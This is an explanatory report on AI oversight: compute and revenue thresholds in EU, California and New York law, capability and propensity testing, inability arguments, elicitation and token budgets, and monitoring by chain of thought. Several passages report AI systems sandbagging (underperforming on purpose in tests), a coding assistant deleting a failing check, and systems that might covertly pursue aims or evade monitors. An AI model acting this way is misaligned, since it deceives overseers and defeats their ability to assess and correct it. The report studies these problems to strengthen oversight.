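# Shared assumptions about AI capabilities in oversight and monitoring

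## What AI oversight consists of and where assumptions enter it

AI oversight means tracking what an AI system can do and what it does, and intervening when something goes wrong. The company that builds the system does most of this work, and governments, outside testers and auditors do the rest. Since 2025, laws in some places have required developers to do part of it. An oversight regime is the set of rules, tests, monitors and reviewers that a developer or government uses to oversee a system.

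Authors disagree about what oversight includes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests advanced AI), divides it into auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim, 2025) separates oversight from control. An oversight regime in the broad sense includes both, since noticing a problem is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. It also includes deciding which systems to look at, which happens before any auditing.

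### The stages, in the order a system meets them

Oversight starts with a rule for deciding whether a system must be overseen at all. Some rules use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the system, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts. A rule could also use performance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best.

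According to the law database AGORA (2025), California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. Developers outside the law's definitions have none of these duties. The law also requires a state office to set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. In the EU, rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) puts the start of enforcement one year later, when the European Commission could begin to request information, seek access to models or recall them.

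Oversight also includes tests, many of them run before release. Some tests measure capability, which is what a system can do if it tries or is made to try. For example, a model has a hacking capability if it can find and exploit a flaw in a web server when given the right tools and instructions. Other tests measure propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A coding assistant that deletes a failing check when it could have fixed the program shows a propensity to cheat.

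Knowing an AI system's capabilities is not enough to know its propensities, or the reverse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on the tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. Propensities also need a different kind of scale. On a capability scale, more is better and a task sets only a minimum level, but a task may call for some caution without too much. The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), therefore gives each test item both a lower and an upper bound, [b_l, b_u].

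Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security and real-time monitoring if testing shows that a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. Some developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a simple safety case, a developer might argue that a model is safe to offer as a public chat assistant because it could not carry out any step of a serious cyberattack in testing. Safety cases based on what a system cannot do are called inability arguments.

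Once the system is in use, monitors watch it. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews what a system does and flags or blocks bad behaviour. For example, a second model might read a coding assistant's commands and halt the session when the assistant opens a file of passwords it does not need. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the testing organisation METR, AI companies, third parties and governments already use AI models as monitors, during training and testing as well as after release. Some monitors review only the system's actions, while others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes while it works on a task.

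In principle, people review serious flags. In a "human in the loop" arrangement, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. In other arrangements, staff review flagged sessions afterwards and decide whether to close an account, change a setting or withdraw a model. After harm or a near miss, investigators use the logs to find out what the system did and which safeguard missed it. Their findings could improve the earlier stages, but so far there are few of them. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting makes it difficult to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

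An audit can bear on any of these stages. It is a formal review of whether a system or an organisation meets a standard or lives up to its own claims. An outside firm might check, say, that a developer really ran every test its safety framework promises. (Taylor and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the examination of a model before deployment.)

### A failed test, and what people conclude from it

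All of these stages produce evidence, but judging whether a system is safe from that evidence also requires assumptions. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the clearest case. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design safe proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the system to do them. If the system succeeds, the developer holds back the release or takes some other precaution.

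Suppose evaluators are worried that a model could break into a company's network. They build a practice network with planted flaws and let the model attack it 50 times, and it never gets in. Those failures are evidence about this model with these instructions, tools and computing time, on this practice network. To conclude that the model cannot break into real networks, the evaluators must also assume that a model with the ability would have got in at least once, which the test did not show.

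Some invented figures show how much the assumption matters. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let q be the chance that a model with the ability would nonetheless fail the whole test. If a model without the ability always fails, then the chance that the model has the ability after all, given that it failed, is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If p is 20% and q is 5%, the failed test lowers the chance to about 1%. If q is 60%, perhaps because the evaluators wrote clumsy instructions, the chance falls only to 13%. The same evidence leads to conclusions that differ by a factor of about ten. Another 50 attempts would not help much, because repetition guards against bad luck but clumsy instructions affect every attempt.

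A success is easier to interpret. A model that gets into the practice network has at least that much ability, whatever the evaluators believed beforehand. The reassuring result, a failure to get in, depends on the assumption, and Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumption usually stays implicit. Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), identifies two premises on which safety cases often rely: that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker forerunners of a dangerous capability before the capability itself arrives.

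Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, extend the point beyond dangerous capabilities. They argue that reading even an ordinary benchmark score as a measure of ability is an inference, because it relies on some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

Every test has to rely on assumptions, and evaluators can often find further evidence for the ones they make. But some assumptions are harder to support. An inability argument needs a complete list of relevant capabilities, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with systems that might covertly pursue aims of their own, acknowledges that there is no agreed procedure for making sure nothing is missing.

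Auditors have the same difficulty with companies that evaluators have with models. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors take for granted. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when a key assumption stops holding. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor similarly says developers should specify which properties of a system their safety claims rely on, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

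### Four kinds of assumption

Some assumptions in AI oversight are about what a system can do, such as that the amount of compute used to train it indicates how capable it is, or that testing would have revealed an ability if the system had it. Others are about how the system behaves, most importantly that it will behave the same way in use as it did in testing.

Other assumptions concern what people can observe of the system. Monitoring the chain of thought is useful only if the text reflects what the system is doing, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists text-based reasoning among the contingent properties of today's systems. The remaining assumptions concern the overseers: whether they can tell bad work from good, have time to look, and have the authority to stop anything. Bengio and colleagues mention two limits here. Human decisions are slow, and people are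 prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny.

Each stage of oversight makes several assumptions, but usually one carries most of the weight.

| Stage | Main assumption | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on coverage | The measure in the rule, such as training compute, picks out the systems that could do serious harm | What a system can do |
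| Capability tests before release | A dangerous ability would show up in the test | What a system can do |
| Propensity tests before release | The system acts in use as it did in the test | How a system behaves |
| Monitoring in use | Bad behaviour leaves signs in what the monitor reads | What people can observe |
| Human review | Reviewers recognise bad behaviour and can act in time | What overseers can do |
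| Incident investigation | Someone notices the harm, and the records show how it came about | What people can observe |

The kinds of assumption are harder to separate in a real failure than in a table. In experiments, researchers have seen models perform below their ability on a test, which they call sandbagging. When that happens, evaluators' mistaken assumption about the model's behavior leads them to underestimate its capabilities.

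### Two senses of "shared"

An assumption can be shared because several safeguards rely on it, or because several parties believe it.

Several safeguards can rely on the belief that a model's chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. Evaluators may read the chain of thought before release for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested, a monitor may read it while the model is in use, and investigators may read it after an incident. If the belief is false, all three can miss the same misbehaviour. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for a single reason. Developers who combine safeguards often appeal to defence in depth, the principle that when one layer fails another will hold. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the principle with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, and their definition requires the layers to be independent,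 which is itself an assumption for AI systems.

In the other sense of "shared", people and institutions hold the same assumption. Developers, regulators and auditors may all believe, for example, that a certain test would reveal a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many such frameworks describe similar methods, though they set different thresholds. If a regulator then relies on the companies' own reports, and an auditor trained at one of the companies, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the developers' own claims. Brundage and colleagues expect outside auditors to guard against groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. That seems right, but an auditor who starts from the same beliefs as the team offers little protection.

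An assumption can be shared across safeguards without being shared across parties, and vice versa. A company may rest all its safeguards on an assumption that its regulator rejects, and a whole field may accept an assumption that supports only one minor check. If an assumption is false, the number of safeguards that rely on it affects how much goes wrong, and the number of parties that believe it affects whether anyone notices the error beforehand.

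Sharing an assumption can also be harmless. A true assumption does no damage however many safeguards rely on it, and parties sometimes agree because the evidence is good. Common methods also let outsiders compare one developer with another. So the questions about AI oversight are whether its assumptions are shared, in either sense, and whether sharing them makes a serious failure more likely or harder to notice.

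## Thresholds that decide which systems are overseen

The rules that decide which AI systems must be overseen usually set a threshold, and extra duties apply only to systems or developers above it. Lawmakers set thresholds for training compute and for the developer's revenue. Developers set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Overseers want to know whether a system could do serious harm, and compute and revenue are only indirect evidence of that.

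### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with "high impact capabilities". The current wording of *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

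The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained a model above it, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

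The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two figures. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% to their current levels.

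The revenue test is based more on which companies can manage regulation than on which models are dangerous. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged in the law that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Under both state laws, a start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework. A company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, however high its revenue.

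Both laws also require large frontier developers to define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, but let the developers decide where to set them.

These rules may still apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU Act may cover models that a company never releases. Both state laws require large frontier developers to assess risks from internal use.

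### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for some large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the parameter.

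A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the US one. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would finish training the 70-billion-parameter model in about 15 days if they ran at half the peak speed the guidelines assume.

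Providers should estimate their training compute before the main training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold.

### How ability can rise without crossing a threshold

Suppose researchers find a training method that produces the same ability with half the compute. A new model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations would then match an older one trained with 12.6 × 10^24, but only the older model would be above the EU threshold. The compute used in experiments that led to the better method would not count either, if those experiments contributed only knowledge. Article 51 of the Act addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make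 that necessary.

Developers can also train an existing model further, through fine-tuning (training on a narrower set of examples) or reinforcement learning (rewarding good results). All three laws add this compute to the total, but a modest amount could greatly change what a model can do. Another 10^24 operations of training on hacking exercises would bring the example model's total only to 7.3 × 10^24, however good it became at hacking.

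If a different company does the further training, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats that company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The state laws are less clear about who is responsible in this case.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, is another gap in the thresholds. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the other model, but they do count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including data the developer later discards.

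A model can become more capable after training without any increase in its training compute. It may solve harder problems if it has time to write out more reasoning, or if it makes many attempts and a program picks the best. It can also do more with tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

| Source of greater ability | Does it add to the EU total? | Does it add to the California and New York totals? |
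|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | No | No |
| Further training by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Further training by another company | That company becomes a provider if it uses over a third of the original compute | Unclear |
| Distillation from a larger model | Only the generation of non-public training data | The definitions do not mention it |
| More computing at the time of use | No | No |
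| Added tools | No | No |

The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor in a designation. The two state laws define a frontier model by compute and have no similar exception for an unusually capable model below 10^26.

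### A capability threshold in practice: GPT-6 Astra

Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because developers apply them by testing the model itself. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
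- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, the first model it had classified at that level. It had said earlier that Astra might reach this level, and had then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. On this test, Astra took control far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system,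 and built working attacks from them.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. It also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. By then it judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The classification still required judgement. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's detailed published results concern browser software and an operating system. It seems reasonable to treat that as enough, though OpenAI had a commercial reason not to. A company in more of a hurry could have asked for more examples before accepting that its model had crossed the threshold, and it would be hard to show that the company had broken its own rule.

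Astra was also the easier kind of case, because the tests found the ability. When a developer places a model below a threshold, its only evidence is that the tests did not find the ability.

### The case for compute thresholds

OpenAI needed a model to test before it could decide on Astra's level, but developers can estimate compute before training, which is a large part of the case for using it in law. Ease of use is another part, and the guidelines describe compute as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. SB 53 reflects similar priorities. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can apply them before training, whether they are simple, and whether outsiders can verify them.

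A compute threshold is simple and gives advance notice of which models it will cover, though later training can still take a model over it. Compute is harder to verify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), published in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines compute as a stand-in for capability. It discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs and of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. The developer supplies the figure, and an outsider without access to its records would struggle to check, for instance, how much private training data it had generated. Whether a particular model has crossed the threshold is therefore easier to dispute than the threshold itself.

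A model trained with more compute isn't always larger. The European Commission's guidelines list a language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, and another with 3.8 billion parameters that took only 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because it was trained on far more text. Only the smaller model exceeds 10^23 operations, the EU's rough threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The Commission allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold and calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

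Supporters can accept all this and still defend compute as a first filter. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests that developers who want to train a model above a compute threshold should have to submit to government supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and delay a release if they found a serious risk. Under this system, compute would only determine which developers are supervised, and supervisors would use their own judgement to assess the risks.

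A threshold used as a first filter may catch some harmless models, which is acceptable if their developers can contest the classification. Under the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though it crossed the threshold. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

This kind of error is likely to become more common. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the threshold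 was still 10^25 in the Act's text of July 27.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and raising the threshold would make it more likely. The Commission could correct the error by designating the model, but someone would have to notice the model first, and its provider would not have had to notify the Commission. The EU's process for this is also new. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had given lower priority.

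The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. If a better model appears, the provider of an older model that can help with a serious cyberattack can then argue for dropping the extra duties, even though the older model still has that ability.

On this evidence, compute is a reasonable way to choose which large training runs to examine first, but being below the threshold is a poor reason to think a model is safe. The California and New York laws use the same figures, so they would miss the same models, and the EU's lower threshold would catch only some of them. A small distilled model with good tools and plenty of computing power at the time of use could stay below all three laws' thresholds.

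## Tests meant to show that a system cannot do something dangerous

A developer that claims a model cannot do something dangerous relies mostly on tests that the model has failed. Evaluators list the threats, design proxy tasks and try to bring out the model's best performance on them, which is known as elicitation. If the model still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability.

Any of the first three steps can go wrong without the results showing anything except that the model failed. Suppose evaluators are worried that a model could help an amateur attack a water company. If they test only whether it can find flaws in software, they won't learn whether it could help the amateur trick an employee into giving away a password. The practice software may also be better protected than the company's, so a model could fail the test and still succeed against the real target. Or the evaluators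 may stop the model after an hour when it needed three.

### The ten assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions behind this reasoning. Three concern existing models, and the other seven concern models that developers have yet to train. These matter because a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if someone steals it. To get a warning in time, developers look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find them.

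| Models | Assumption | Can evaluators justify it for misuse by people? | Can they justify it for systems acting on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | The list of threats is complete | Perhaps, with expert help | Much harder, since a system may notice routes that people miss |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task too | Perhaps | Unclear how |
| Existing | Elicitation was good enough | Perhaps, if evaluators have better access than attackers | Unclear how |
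| Future | The list of threats covers the next models | Not yet | No |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
| Future | Elicitation of the precursors was good enough | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Future | The gap in compute between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it | No | No |
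| Future | Evaluators track everything that raises ability | Perhaps, if developers must report honestly | Perhaps, if developers must report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not yet, for lack of a track record | Not yet, for lack of a track record |

Tests for misuse are more promising because evaluators need to find only what a malicious person could find, and a developer can give them advantages that such a person lacks. For example, evaluators might work with a version of the model that has had no safety training and fine-tune it on hacking exercises, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. For a system that acts on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, and they don't know where that limit is. The system might also underperform on purpose.

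Using a proxy task to show that a system cannot do something dangerous assumes that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Evaluators can partly meet this condition by choosing a proxy that is easier than the real task. A person who cannot pick a simple padlock, for example, will not open a bank vault. Applying the same reasoning to a model assumes that the two tasks need the same skill, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that an AI system may reach a dangerous result by a route no human would take, which might not require the tested skill.

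Precursors have a similar weakness, since they give warning only if they appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a fixed order, such as writing basic programs before complicated ones with hidden back doors. But for most dangerous abilities, nobody has established such an order. A single change in training could also produce a precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

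### A cyber inability argument written out

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the whole inference for hacking. They work at UK AISI and at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Their method is to break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Wherever they break a claim up or replace it with another, they add a side-claim that has to hold for the step to be valid. One branch of the template runs as follows:

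1. **The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.** The developer divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Since nobody can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, the evidence on novel attacks is a plan to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.
2. **The model does not make conventional attacks unacceptably likely.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. An example is a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest combinations, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
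3. **The model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.** The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves success by finding a string of characters hidden in the target system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them.
4. **The model scored below the apprentice's level.** The evidence is the test results, independent review of them, and records of how hard the evaluators tried.

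The assumptions from the table reappear in the side-claims. At step 2 the developer must argue that it chose the right combinations, at step 3 that the exercises predict success against real targets, and at step 4 that elicitation was adequate. Goemans and colleagues suggest evidence for most of these side-claims, such as experiments that measure how real non-experts and apprentices score on the exercises. A few have no evidence behind them, including the claim that careless testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test would miss an ability.

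Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons a step could fail. Some methods of attack are state secrets, so a developer cannot put them on its list. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. A government's hackers could fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the evaluators did. For this last kind of gap, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, set far enough below the dangerous level that an attacker could improve the model somewhat without making it dangerous.

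That advice is sensible, but a developer can choose the margin only if it has some idea how much elicitation could improve. The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues would like later versions to attach probabilities to claims, and even a rough attempt at this shows how much the conclusion depends on the quality of the test.

### How much depends on elicitation

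The earlier formula for the practice network applies here too. Let p again be the chance before testing, and let s be 1 − q, the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there. Ignoring false positives, the chance that a model which failed has the ability anyway is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

With p at 30% and s at 95%, this is 0.015 / 0.715, or about 2%. With s at 50%, it is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. Other values give:

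| Chance that the test reveals the ability | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 54% |

Besides elicitation, s depends on whether the threat list includes the right danger and whether the proxy tracks it. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being good enough, independently of the others, then s is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A 30% prior then falls only to about 10%, which is five times the risk calculated from the 95% figure, even if evaluators are careful at every step.

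The result also depends on p, the prior probability that the model has the capability, which has been rising. When models could barely write a working program, a low p for serious hacking was reasonable, and even a mediocre test could support a claim of inability. Suppose a model fails the test. For the remaining probability that it has the capability to be below 1%, s, the probability that the test would have detected the capability, has to be about 98% if p is 30%, but 99.6% if p is 70%. If a developer reuses last year's test on a much stronger model, a failure therefore gives weaker support for a claim of inability.

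Researchers can't determine s from a test report, but they can retest a model with more effort and see whether the result changes.

### What happened when evaluators tried harder

In an older test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on only 5% of the cases involving a common type of memory error. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the program around a model that supplies tools and feeds back results. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the model then succeeded on 71% of the cases with a single attempt and on all of them with several. If a developer had considered 50% dangerous and cautiously set its warning threshold at 25%, the model would have looked safe by a wide margin on the first test.

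More recent work has varied the number of tokens a model may use before the test ends. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold. Even at the 50-million limit, an attempt cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60.

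UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget stops models from completing the tasks that matter most for a claim of inability. The budget also affects forecasts, since the trend in this measure over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

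Results outside hacking are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. They then compared the scores with those at the usual token budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
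|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

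The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench is the real exception, because models hardly improved with more than 600 times as many tokens.

The models could do more than HealthBench had measured. McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as passed if any one of them was good enough. The pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. A user can benefit from this only if they recognise the good attempt. That is often easy in hacking, because an attack either works or doesn't, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks whether they worked. For the same reason, according to UK AISI, more tokens help most when a model can check its own work. Better elicitation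 is therefore more likely to undermine an argument that a model cannot hack than an argument that it cannot do a task with slow or unclear feedback.

Models also give up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that a model trying to exploit software flaws judged its task impossible at some point in 86% of runs under one set-up, and that the same model achieved more at a lower cost under another.

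More effort does not always uncover more ability, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling one model's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference on hacking tasks, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. It had apparently been using its tokens unproductively.

These results suggest that s is well below 95% when recent models are tested for hacking with a small token budget. They also suggest that s falls over time if evaluators keep the same set-up, because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones did.

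### What a failed test is still worth

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound, since evaluators have no principled way of telling when elicitation is complete. Barnett and Thiergart accept that lower bounds are useful, since they give a developer the minimum ability that its safeguards have to withstand.

A failed test lowers the chance of danger whenever s is above zero, and evaluators can learn something about s from how the score changes as the model uses more tokens. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound. If it levelled off long before, inability is a better explanation. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within a budget of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues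 think the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. They add that a model whose score has levelled off may still do better with another scaffold, so the result is evidence of inability but not proof.

For misuse, it is enough for evaluators to be better at elicitation than the people they are worried about, even if they can't prove that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A well-funded team with special access to the model is probably better than amateurs. That claim is much harder to defend when the attacker is a government, and it also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, staying secret. Once a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the evaluators did and keep trying for years after the evaluators have stopped.

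None of this applies to a system acting on its own, where the relevant comparison is with what the system itself could do. Barnett and Thiergart's objection seems strongest there. A flat curve shows that more effort with one set-up no longer improves results, but a system outside the test could use a different one.

### Where inability arguments are still available

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. For the leading models of late 2026, whether this is still true depends on the danger.

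Hacking tests can mostly no longer support a claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because a suite that models pass in full doesn't show what they cannot do. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours.

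On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until September 1. OpenAI therefore took these precautions three and a half weeks before it had proof of danger, because it could no longer credibly claim that the model lacked the capability. A rule that required a test to demonstrate the danger first would have allowed it to wait.

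The case for releasing Astra then rested on safeguards. In its system card, OpenAI (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly attributes Fable's general availability to its strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

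In biology, the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability now concerns a higher threshold. Anthropic accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is the company's CB-1 level. But it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

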